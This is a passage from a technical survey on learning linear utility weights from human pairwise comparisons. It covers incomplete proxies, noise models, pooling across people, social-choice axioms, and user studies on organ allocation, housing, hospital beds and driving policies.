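That need not be harmful, since the lower limit may be acceptable. The main theorem states when it is harmful. If, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded), then every incomplete proxy eventually drives the person's utility to any given level or below, however low, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds: if all incomplete proxies have this effect for all levels, then these sets are compact. Loosely, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

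Linear utility does not satisfy this automatically. Suppose the resource limit is speed + safety ≤ 1 and the person values safety twice as much as speed. A robot that optimises only safety gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, so utility can keep rising forever even though the proxy ignores speed. For a linear utility, the guarantee requires that each further unit of some attributes uses more resources than the last. Under the limit e^speed + e^safety ≤ 2, for example, raising speed from 0.49 to 0.69 lowers safety from −1 to −5, and utility falls from −1.5 to −9.3.

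Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a content recommender whose true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four values can sum to at most 100. The recommender starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with a utility of 18, and the best possible state is 5 on everything, with a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, its optimum is about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the true utility is 14.1. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, while the system uses up spare resources, and then falls as it takes resources from diversity and well-being.

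Searching for policies with high θ̂·f is an optimisation of this kind whenever the feature list is incomplete. The harm depends on how far the search can push a neglected property, so choosing among ten existing robots is much safer than using the same weights to generate thousands of new ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain if the agent keeps the attributes missing from the proxy at their starting values. The person can also gain by changing the proxy at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that give the most utility per unit of resource. This second guarantee holds only if changes between updates are small and the agent doesn't waste resources. It also depends on being able to change which attributes the proxy includes. PASTEL returns to the user between searches too, but the user's answers change only the weights.

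### Linear utility

Even when the list is complete, a person's utility may depend on the features in a way that no set of weights can reproduce. A linear utility is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, and each contribution is proportional to that feature's value.

Decision theorists analyse the first requirement through preferential independence, a concept that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made standard in work on decisions with several objectives. A group of features is preferentially independent of the others if a person ranks policies that differ only within the group the same way, whatever values the other features have. Suppose a third feature of the delivery robot is the share of its parcels that are hot drinks. A person might give up 0.2 of speed for 0.1 of smoothness when the robot carries mostly drinks, but hardly any speed for the same gain when it carries paper.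 Speed and smoothness are then not preferentially independent of the share of hot drinks.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a sum of the form v₁(f₁) + … + v_d(f_d) can rank policies as a person does if the person's preferences are continuous, at least three features matter, and every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest. If only two features matter, the result requires an additional condition. The functions v₁, …, v_d can be curved, so assuming a linear utility is stricter than assuming a sum of this form.

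The value of a feature often changes at a threshold. Suppose smoothness is worth 4 per unit up to 0.5, the point at which parcels stop breaking, and nothing above it. If the robots' smoothness values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best straight line has a slope of 2. It predicts a gain of 0.4 both for going from 0.2 to 0.4 and for going from 0.7 to 0.9, but the true gains are 0.8 and zero. The estimate also depends on which robots the person saw. If all of them had a smoothness above 0.5, the weight would be zero, and the learned utility would include no penalty for a robot that is rough enough to break parcels.

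Interactions between features can affect which policy ranks highest. Robots A, B and C lie on a straight line in feature space, so a linear utility always scores B between the other two, unless all three tie. But a person who has little use for a robot that is fast but shaky, or smooth but slow, might have a utility of 10 × speed × smoothness. B then scores highest at 3.0, while C scores 2.7 and A scores 0.9. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the simplest case of this limit on linear utilities. With three options at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear utility can produce only two of the six possible rankings.

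Policies that mix two others give a similar contradiction. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) give the example of a comfortable driving policy, a fast one and a third that follows each half the time. 60 percent of people prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, but a majority prefers the mixture to each of the others. If every feature is an average over runs, the mixture's features are halfway between those of the other two policies. Under a linear utility, each person's probabilities of choosing the mixture over the comfortable policy and over the fast one must then sum to 1. The population averages also sum to 1, so neither noise nor differences between people can explain both majorities.

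Bhatia and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people want acceptable performance on both criteria. Their method lets a designer set this as a target, such as satisfying at least 40 percent of people on comfort and 40 percent on speed. They also prove that for some targets, no weighting of the criteria singles out the best policy. The theorem applies here only by analogy, because their criteria are the shares of comparisons that a policy wins rather than features of the policy.

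### Transformed features and the case for simplicity

The designer can often restore linearity by changing the feature map. If the features are speed, smoothness and their product, the interaction above is a linear utility with weights (0, 0, 10). The threshold becomes linear if the designer replaces smoothness with the smaller of smoothness and 0.5. Milani and colleagues also say that an appropriate φ can capture non-linear preferences.

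Adding all squares and pairwise products turns 4 features into 14, and adding all cubic terms as well gives 34. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to d, so it rises by a factor of about 3.5 or 8.5. The weights also become harder to interpret, because the rate at which the person trades speed for smoothness now varies from policy to policy. Adding a few terms chosen for a reason is better than adding all of them, but the designer then has to know roughly where the threshold or interaction lies.

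Without a formula, the assumption that more of each feature is never worse is too weak to learn from when the list of features is long. Suppose each of ten features is either good or bad, and a person accepts every policy with more than five good features and rejects every policy with fewer than five. There are 252 possible profiles with exactly five good features, and none of them dominates another. The person could accept any combination of these profiles without violating the assumption, so their answer about one doesn't help predict their answers about the others. With 20 features, there are 184,756 profiles with exactly ten good features.

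Zilberstein and colleagues make this difficulty precise with an exponential lower bound for finding the outcome with the highest combined utility for two people. The bound holds even if both utilities take only the values 0 and 1 and the procedure may fail a third of the time. Fully learning both utilities would be enough to find this outcome, so learning them is at least as hard. Zilberstein and colleagues use the result to motivate linear utilities.

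The bound is a good argument for assuming some structure, but it doesn't show that the structure should be linear. For example, a sum of piecewise-linear functions, one per feature with three segments each, needs only 3d weights. The bound also applies to exact optimisation in the worst case, and it matters little when there are few features. With four good-or-bad features, only six profiles have exactly two good ones, and a person could judge all six in a few minutes.

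### Noise that depends only on the utility difference

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses simple scalability, the assumption that each option has a position on a single utility scale and that the randomness of a choice between two options depends only on their positions. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

The psychologist Amos Tversky had a well-known objection to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. Offered Paris or Paris with a small sum of money added, they choose the trip with the money 99 percent of the time. In the model, this means that the money adds 4.6 to the trip's utility. The person should then also choose Paris with the money over Rome 99 percent of the time, which is implausible, because a few dollars hardly matter to someone undecided between two cities.

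Tversky's alternative model, elimination by aspects, avoids this. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) describes each option in the model as a set of aspects, each with a positive utility. The person picks an aspect with probability proportional to its utility, eliminates the options that lack it, and repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the options share don't affect the choice. If Paris and Rome each have a utility of 1 and the bonus has a utility of 0.02, a person choosing between the two Paris trips always takes the one with the bonus, because the trips differ only in the bonus. Between Paris with the bonus and Rome, the person chooses Paris with probability 1.02/2.02, or 50.5 percent.

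For two options with no aspects in common, the formula reduces to the ratio of worths in the original Bradley–Terry model. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) prove more generally that multinomial logit, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, is a special case of elimination by aspects. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore most plausible when the options are about equally distinct and least plausible when some are near-copies, such as the many produced by a program that makes small changes to decision trees.

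Two delivery robots might be identical except that one is 0.01 faster. If the person sees their feature tables and picks the faster one 99 percent of the time, logistic regression fits a weight of 460 on speed to match that consistency. This case is extreme, but milder variation in difficulty also distorts the weights. *Is Complexity the Problem?* contrasts simple scalability with models that divide the utility difference by the difficulty of the comparison, which can depend on any attributes of the two options. In the notation used here, β then varies from pair to pair.

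Suppose the true weights are 2 for speed and 4 for smoothness, and β is 3 when only one feature differs but 1 when the person has to weigh one feature against another. Half the questions compare robots that differ only by 0.5 in speed, and the other half compare C with A:

| Pair | Feature difference | True utility difference | β | Share choosing the better robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 3 | 95% |
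| C and A | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | 88% |

A model with β = 1 fits both shares exactly with a weight of 6 on speed and 7 on smoothness. A unit of smoothness then appears to be worth 1.17 units of speed instead of 2, so the learner ranks D above B, although the person values them equally. Even unlimited answers to the same two questions would give the same weights.

### When people look only at the biggest differences

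The difficulty of a comparison also affects which features people consider. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano (2020) propose that a person comparing two options uses only the features that stand out. In one version of their model, the person uses the t features on which the options differ most. The model sets the other features to zero in the difference x and keeps the logistic probability. It assumes the person would use all the features to rank every option at once, so θ still defines a true ranking.

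This can produce cycles. Suppose a person gives a weight of 3 to each of three features but looks only at the largest difference (t = 1):

| Robot | Speed | Smoothness | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| J | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| K | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

All three have a total utility of 5.4. But H scores 0.6 higher than J on speed, which is the largest difference between them, so the person picks H with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or 86 percent. For the same reason, the person picks J over K for smoothness and K over H for quietness, each 86 percent of the time. No utility function can rank H above J, J above K and K above H. If the three pairs come up equally often, the best linear fit predicts 50 percent for each, so a very consistent person looks like someone who answers at random.

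Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that people make such cyclical choices consistently and predictably under some experimental conditions. Choices can also contradict the model without forming a cycle. Bower and Balzano cite people's comparisons of how compact electoral districts are, in which district A beat B 100 percent of the time, B beat C 67 percent, and A beat C only 70 percent. A single scale would put A even further above C than above B, so A should beat C at least as often as it beats B.

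The fix is simple if the designer knows which features people look at, because the model is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences in those features alone. Bower and Balzano prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when these restricted differences span all d dimensions. If quietness is never among the most visible differences, its weight cannot be learned from any number of answers. Selecting features by the largest difference also requires them to have comparable units.

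### Weights that change over time

A person's weights may shift while they answer, for instance as they learn what robots can do. Suppose the weights start at (4, 2), favouring speed, and change to (2, 4) halfway through. The person would choose C over A 31 percent of the time in the first half and 88 percent in the second, or 60 percent overall. The estimated weights would then be a compromise that doesn't fit the answers in either half.

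Whether more answers help depends on how the learner uses them. Maximum likelihood gives the first answer as much influence as the latest, so old preferences lose influence only slowly. They lose it faster under the one-step update with a fixed step size. With a single feature, a feature difference of 1, α = 0.4 and predictions near 50 percent, each new answer reduces the influence of earlier ones by about 10 percent. After 20 new answers, 12 percent of that influence is left. But the estimate never becomes precise, because useful answers lose influence too.

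Some changes in preference follow a pattern, such as wanting quieter robots on meeting days. Adding the day as a feature has no effect, because both options in a pair have the same day. The designer has to add products, such as meeting day × quietness, so that a feature's weight can depend on the kind of day.

### Pooling people with different weights

A company may combine answers from many customers to get more data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the customer's identity as hidden context, which affects the answers but is not an input to the model. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to come up and each option has its own score, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of beating the other options.

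A Borda ranking of two options can depend on a third. Suppose 60 percent of customers rank three robots X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. Y beats X only 40 percent of the time but always beats Z, so it averages 70 percent and ranks first. Without Z, X would rank first. So when a program keeps generating policies, a new one can change the ranking of two old ones even if nobody's preferences change.

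The Borda count also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college advice chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80 percent of users and raises it by 2 for the other 20 percent. Its average effect is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 2 = +0.32, but users prefer to leave it out in 80 percent of comparisons.

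This assumes that each user always picks the option they like better. If each user's answers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the high-income users, who hardly care, choose the grant information 47.5 percent of the time, and the low-income users choose it 88 percent of the time. The grant information then wins 56 percent of comparisons overall, so the comparisons partly reflect how strongly users care. How much they reflect this depends on whether people who care less answer less consistently.

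Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a case where pooling is harmless. If the hidden context adds independent and identically distributed deviations across options, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise, no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a spread of utilities for each option instead of a single number. It also gives r², the share of the variation in utility that the observed features explain. They tested it on a dataset in which some people judged chatbot responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop correctly indicates that the combined data mix two goals, but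 a low r² alone doesn't identify the cause, because missing features, differences between people and ordinary response noise all lower it.

### One linear utility for everyone

Fitting a single weight vector θ to everyone's comparisons can also violate two requirements from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the model must rank it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the majority's preferences whenever these form a ranking that some weight vector can produce. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both.

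Their construction is easy to adapt to robots. Two thirds of users have weights (1, 1) on speed and smoothness, and one third have weights (−1, 0) because they want slow robots. Both groups compare three robots whose standardised features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). They rank these in opposite orders, and the best single weight vector for the pooled comparisons is about (0.47, 0). Both groups prefer a robot at (−0.1, 0.2) to the one at (0, 0), but the pooled model scores it lower, at −0.047 against 0. Adding near-copies of the robots to the data, so that people compare such pairs directly, does not fix the error, because small differences have little influence on the fit.

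Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the length of the weight vector θ. Disagreement between users keeps the weights from growing, and comparisons with large or common feature differences have the most influence on how that length is divided among the features. Small differences get too little weight, even if everyone agrees about them. A fixed limit on the length of θ can cause the same error even when all the comparisons come from one person who never makes a mistake.

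A table with a separate score for each option does not violate Pareto optimality in this way, so the problem comes from sharing weights. Transforming the features doesn't reliably solve it, since Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks. Balanced data helps. In an idealised setting where all feature differences have the same length and point equally often in every direction, the linear model respects unanimous preferences, though it can still contradict the majority.

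Ge, Halpern and colleagues instead replace the loss with a voting rule. The rule fills the ranking from the top, giving priority to options that win the most majority comparisons, and allows only rankings that some θ can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. This satisfies both requirements if each person's ranking is linear. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by allowing each option a small correction to its linear score, and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies the requirements. The corrections can't be used to score new options, so Nasipuri and colleagues also developed a method that improves the linear part. This method reduced violations by 16 percent compared with a pooled linear Bradley–Terry model on a dataset with labels from individual annotators.

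When the list of features is short, a company can estimate the weights separately for each customer. Estimating four weights takes few answers, whereas estimating a separate score for every policy would take too many to be practical for each customer. The company then has to combine the customers' weights openly, and should first put them on a common scale. Otherwise, customers who answer more consistently would count for more, because their estimated weights are larger.

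### Which errors disappear with more answers

| Failure | As answers of the same kind accumulate |
|---|---|
| Omitted feature, unrelated to the others | The other weights keep roughly the right ratios, but scores of individual policies stay wrong |
| Omitted feature that moves with a measured one | The measured feature's weight settles on a biased value |
| Curved utility or interactions | The weights settle on an average over the policies compared |
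| Noise that varies between pairs | The ratios of the weights can settle on wrong values |
| Weights that change | The error fades only if the new weights last and recent answers come to dominate |
| Different people, recorded anonymously | The weights settle on a compromise that may contradict everyone |
| Different people, identified and fitted separately | Each person's estimate improves |

Standard errors can't be used to detect the lasting failures, because they measure only the uncertainty that comes from having few answers. In the example with the unmeasured safety margin, suppose the speed differences have a standard deviation of 1 and most answers are close to 50 percent. The true weight on speed is 1, but its 95 percent interval is about 0 to 0.8 after 100 answers and 0.36 to 0.44 after 10,000. The pessimistic rule for choosing a policy has the same weakness because its penalty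 shrinks as answers accumulate. After 10,000 answers, it would be almost as likely as the greedy rule to choose the fast, dangerous robot.

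## What studies with people have found

Simulated users are built to meet the four conditions. Real people may care about something the designer left out, lose patience or answer carelessly, so they are a much harder test of the linear model.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

In the most complete study, Zilberstein and colleagues learned people's weights for the outcomes of heart allocation in the United States and then optimised a policy for those weights. Participants compared tables of six outcomes, which the researchers had refined with clinical experts. The program scales each outcome so that its range has length 1 and more is always better. Each weight is therefore the value of going from the worst end of the range to the best:

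| Outcome | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients who get no transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate of patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
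| Average distance a heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The mean weights imply that one more life year per heart is worth about 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival. But participants disagreed a great deal. The standard deviation of the weight on outcomes for hard-to-match patients is larger than its mean, so a few participants must have cared about this outcome far more than the rest.

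Zilberstein and colleagues shared the survey with members of academic communities. Of the 26 people who finished, 14 had a doctorate. The elicitation algorithm, which combines cutting planes with sieving, needed about 40 comparisons per person, ranging from 17 to 74.

Each participant then answered ten random questions that the algorithm had not used. The learned weights predicted 75.8 percent of these answers, or 80.0 percent excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers. With only 26 people, the 95 percent interval for the first figure runs from about 69 to 82 percent. Individual participants' scores are even less informative, because their standard deviation was 16 percentage points and chance alone would produce about 14 with ten questions each.

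Zilberstein and colleagues also report an accuracy of 91.2 percent under a much more lenient standard, which counts the model as correct whenever it puts the two utilities within 0.1 of each other. If the random profiles are spread evenly over all directions, the reported weights imply that roughly half of all pairs are this close. A model that got the size of every utility difference right but guessed which profile had the higher utility would then score about 75 percent.

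### Could a language model predict the answers better?

A linear utility cannot represent a rule such as "survival matters most until it reaches 80 percent", but a participant can explain such a rule in words. For the 13 participants (half of the total) who wrote at least one explanation, Zilberstein and colleagues used language models to predict the ten held-out answers from the earlier comparisons, answers and explanations. In a second version, the prompt also included the linear model's weights and prediction. A third version used the linear prediction when the two policies' utilities differed by more than 0.1, and otherwise used the language model's prediction from the second version.

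| Language model | On its own | With the linear prediction as a hint | Only for close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The linear utility alone predicted 82.3 percent. None of the nine combinations beat it, and the hint improved all three language models. However, the study had only 130 answers, ten from each of 13 people, so the linear utility beat the best combination by just four answers. The result supports using the simpler model, but it is weak evidence that people's preferences are linear, because the language models had to find any curve or threshold from about 40 examples and may have missed one.

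### What the optimised heart policy achieves

To get a single utility function, Zilberstein and colleagues put every participant's weights on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a neural network to allocate hearts, using records from January to March 2019. During training, it imitated an optimiser that knew in advance which donors and patients would arrive. A simulation with real records from April to December 2019 compared the result with the current policy and with a greedy policy, which gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years:

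| Outcome | Current | Greedy | Optimised | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
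| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Competitive ratio | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The competitive ratio divides a policy's utility by the utility of an allocation with perfect foresight. Both utilities are calculated with the elicited function, so the ratio measures how well the network optimises that function, not whether the function is right. If participants also cared about a seventh outcome, the optimised policy could do badly on it and still have a ratio of 0.95. The held-out answers are the only evidence on whether the function is right, and they concern hypothetical tables. Zilberstein and colleagues do not report asking participants to choose between the current policy and the optimised one.

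The ratio also depends on the zero point of the utility scale, which comparisons can't determine. For example, adding 1 to every utility would raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.89. A better measure is the share of the possible improvement over the current policy, because the zero point cancels. The optimised policy achieves 84 percent of the improvement that perfect foresight would bring, and the greedy policy achieves 77 percent.

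About nine tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over the current one comes from life years. Life years are predicted with statistical survival models, so the size of the advantage depends on those models as well as on people's weights. Whether the optimised policy beats the current one depends less on the weights, because it is better on every outcome except distance. The weights matter more for the choice between the optimised and the greedy policy. The greedy policy is slightly better on life years and on transplants within a year, while the optimised policy is better for both disadvantaged groups and on distance. Waiting-list survival has the second-largest weight but hardly affects any of these choices, because all four policies score between 87.3 and 87.6 percent.

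### Housing and hospital beds

Zilberstein and colleagues learn the weights first and then build a policy, whereas in other work on public services the person chooses among policies that already exist in simulation. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this, applied mainly to allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The method keeps every weight vector that fits the person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency in them. It recommends the policy with the highest worst-case utility under those vectors and picks the questions that improve this worst case the most.

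The policies are small decision trees that give each person a probability of receiving long-term supportive housing, short-term rental help or services only. Vayanos and colleagues describe each tree by 17 features. One is the expected number of people who still have housing after a year, and two measure the size of the tree. The other 14 concern fairness:

- the same housing outcome for each of ten groups by race, age and gender
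- the outcome of the worst-off group for race, for age and for gender
- the number of protected characteristics, such as race, that the tree tests

Including the worst-off group's outcome as a feature lets a linear utility express concern for whoever does worst. Vayanos and colleagues combined predictions with records of 22,165 people to estimate outcomes under trees that no agency has ever used. They call this a numerical case study based on historical data. The study is a good example of how to build features for a public policy, but it provides little evidence on how officials would answer the comparison questions.

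In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues tested the method with 250 workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They kept 193 after excluding repeat attempts and participants who showed signs of inattention. Participants imagined working in a hospital in May 2020 that had too few critical care beds for its COVID-19 patients.

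The options were 25 randomly generated decision trees that rank patients by age and days waited. Johnston and colleagues simulated each tree with British data and recorded 16 features:

| Features | Number | Did participants see them? |
|---|---|---|
| Life years saved | 1 | Yes |
| Overall survival | 1 | Yes |
| Survival in each age group | 6 | Yes |
| Chance of getting a bed in each age group | 6 | Yes |
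| How unequal survival and access are across age groups | 2 | No |

Johnston and colleagues left the last two out of the display because they are hard to read. Participants could still respond to inequality, since the table showed every age group.

Each person answered ten questions that the method selected and ten random ones. Half of the participants started with the selected questions and half with the random ones, and everyone solved three short reasoning puzzles between the two sets. The program then recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the person chose between the two, so each participant served as their own control. According to Johnston and colleagues, an earlier marketing study of 2,255 wine consumers used a similar design.

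In the final question, 94 people preferred the policy from the selected questions, 61 preferred the one from the random questions, and 38 had no preference. A gap this large would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.01). Johnston and colleagues describe the advantage as 21 percent, which is the difference of 33 people divided by the 155 who had a preference. Of those 155, 61 percent preferred the policy from the selected questions.

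Milani and colleagues found no advantage for selected questions in simulation, so this is useful evidence that selection can help with real people. But the test favoured the selected questions, because both recommendations used the worst-case rule those questions were designed for. Another way of fitting the answers, such as ridge regression, might have made better use of the random questions.

The experiment also can't show whether the estimated weights were accurate. Ten answers are too few to determine 16 weights, and Johnston and colleagues don't report held-out accuracy. They also don't claim that either recommendation was the person's favourite among the 25 policies.

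Johnston and colleagues conclude that preferences were diverse, partly because 128 of the 193 participants gave a unique sequence of answers to the selected questions. Noise in the answers could explain much of this uniqueness. If two people with identical preferences each give their usual answer 90 percent of the time, all ten of their answers will match only about 14 percent of the time. The final choices are better evidence of diversity, since they were spread over many policies.

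### Comparing patients instead of policies

In earlier work on organ allocation, Freedman and co-authors (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, scored whole patient profiles from the answers, and used the scores in an algorithm that matches donors with patients. Johnston and colleagues note that participants answered an exhaustive set of questions. This is practical only for a short list of profiles, because 8 profiles form 28 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

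For its new lung allocation system, the US transplant network asked people to compare attributes rather than concrete options. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which matters more when all else is equal. This method needs few questions, but how much distance matters depends on whether one patient is 10 or 1,000 miles further away. Comparing two concrete options avoids this problem because it specifies both amounts.

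Policymakers who allocate kidneys have also moved towards comparing outcomes. *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* (2020) describes how a US committee examines the simulated results of many candidate policies when it revises the rules for allocating deceased-donor kidneys. The paper treats choosing which questions to ask before recommending a policy as an optimisation problem.

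### A mixture that beat every linear winner

The heart study gives some support to a linear utility, but a driving study by Bhatia and colleagues found a preference that is hard to explain with one. They built five driving policies, A to E, and recorded how each behaved on an empty road, among cones and in traffic. Fifty people compared all ten pairs, judging which policy was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash. They also said which policy they would rather ride with.

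Participants also rated how important each criterion was, but their average ratings were almost equal, from 0.18 to 0.22. Bhatia and colleagues tried nine sets of weights, including these ratings and weights from a regression of the overall choices on the five criteria. Policy C won under all nine and also won the overall comparisons.

Bhatia and colleagues then used their target-based method to build two mixtures of the policies. The second mixture, R2, picks a policy at random every 18 time steps, choosing E 65 percent of the time and C 31 percent. In a second phase with 41 people, 66 percent preferred R2 to C. If a mixture's features are the averages of its policies' features, a linear utility that ranks C above the other policies can't rank R2 above C.

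The evidence is only suggestive. The p-value is 0.03, but Bhatia and colleagues tested two mixtures, and correcting for both tests doubles it to 0.06. The other mixture lost to C by 71 to 29 percent. Switching policies during a drive may also produce behaviour that is not an average of the originals. For example, a car that switches from E to C in traffic may reach positions that neither policy would reach alone.

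### Drivers whose preferences needed another feature

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether a short feature list was good enough. Fifteen licensed drivers compared short simulated drives. The researchers wrote four features, for staying in the lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Each driver answered 100 selected questions, then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone.

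Katz and colleagues first considered selecting questions by information gain. One resulting question was a choice between a car that crashes repeatedly and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The answer would have been informative about the weights, but neither drive was realistic. The researchers instead showed people drives that were each optimal for some plausible weight vector, and chose vectors different enough that the drives could be told apart.

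The researchers then added a fifth feature, which a small neural network learned from each person's answers. It improved accuracy on the test questions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 percent. The exception was the driver whose answers the original four features predicted best. If the fifth feature had made no real difference, an improvement for at least 14 of 15 people would be very unlikely.

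A linear utility over the four original features was therefore not sufficient for most of these drivers. The network probably didn't capture a new property of the drive, because its main inputs were the car's lane position, distance from the other car, heading and speed, and the original features already use nearly the same quantities. It may mostly have corrected the shape of the original features or added interactions between them. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight ahead, although there was already a feature for heading. A designer who saw only the higher accuracy might look for a missing measurement when a different formula would be enough.

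### Dropouts, haste and changing answers

Even comparisons take effort, and in the heart study 26 people finished while another 22 quit after about eight questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues removed those 22, so the results describe only the 54 percent who finished. Engagement seems to matter even among the finishers. The linear model predicted 82.3 percent of held-out answers for the 13 who wrote explanations, which implies about 69 percent for the other 13.

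The COVID-19 participants averaged six and a half minutes on 21 comparisons and three puzzles, or about 16 seconds per item. Each comparison showed 14 numbers per policy. Few people could weigh all of them in that time, and many probably looked at only a few large differences, as in Bower and Balzano's model. The weights would then partly reflect which numbers caught people's attention. Only 9 percent of answers were "No preference", and more than half of the participants never chose it, so some close calls were probably guesses.

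Mistakes are particularly harmful when each answer permanently rules out some weights. The heart algorithm's first phase allowed for errors of only 0.01 in utility. In the held-out questions, about 6 percent of answers that expressed a preference contradicted the learned utility by more than 0.1. If people made errors of that size equally often while the algorithm was learning, a typical participant would have made two or three in 40 questions. This estimate is rough, because some of the contradictions may come from wrong weights rather than participants' mistakes. The COVID-19 method allowed for larger errors, up to a total of about 0.57 in utility across a participant's ten answers.

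A change of mind causes the same problem. Suppose a learner searches for t, the weight on speed, by repeatedly halving its range. The person starts at t = 0.3, so the first answer rules out everything above 0.5. If the person later values speed more and t rises to 0.7, the estimate will move towards 0.5 but can never exceed it.

Unstable answers also limit how accurate any model can be. If a person gives their usual answer to each question with probability r, independently each time, two answers to the same question agree with probability

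r² + (1 − r)².

If 82 percent of repeated answers agree, even a perfect model would predict only 90 percent of single answers. If 70 percent agree, the limit is about 82 percent. A model with 80 percent accuracy would have some room for improvement in the first case and almost none in the second. A person who remembers their first answer and repeats it would make the limit look too high, so questions should be repeated much later.

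### What held-out accuracy can and cannot show

Only two of the four studies with participants measured how well the weights predict new answers:

| Study | People | What they compared | Features | Questions per person | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zilberstein and colleagues | 26 | Tables of outcomes | 6 | About 40, plus 10 for testing | Held-out answers |
| Johnston and colleagues | 193 | Tables for 25 policies | 16 | 21 | Choice between two recommended policies |
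| Bhatia and colleagues | 50, then 41 | Driving policies | 5 criteria | 10 pairs in the first phase | Choice between a mixture and the linear winner |
| Katz and colleagues | 15 | Single drives | 4, then 5 | 100, plus 75 for testing | Held-out answers |

High accuracy shows that the weights are useful for predicting answers to similar questions. In the heart study, guessing would have been right about half the time, so 80 percent accuracy means the six outcomes and their weights capture much of what determined people's choices between the tables.

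The remaining 20 percent could come from noisy answers or from a utility that isn't linear, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. A person with an exactly linear utility who answers with Bradley–Terry noise at β = 15 would agree with their own true weights on about 80 percent of random pairs like those in the heart study. A consistent person with a curved utility could produce the same figure, but only this person's model would need new features.

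Accuracy can also be high when an important feature is missing. The held-out questions in the heart study showed the same six outcomes as the earlier questions, so the model could predict every answer and still recommend a policy that a participant would reject because of something the table left out. Held-out accuracy is a better test of the feature list in Katz and colleagues' study, where the drivers watched the car move.

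The test questions also need to resemble the choices that the weights will later be used to make. Waiting-list survival could range from 50 to 100 percent in the heart questions, but it differed by only 0.3 percentage points among the simulated policies. A model might predict people's choices well when the differences are large, but poorly when they involve small trade-offs between realistic policies. An optimiser makes the mismatch worse because it searches for unusual combinations of features.

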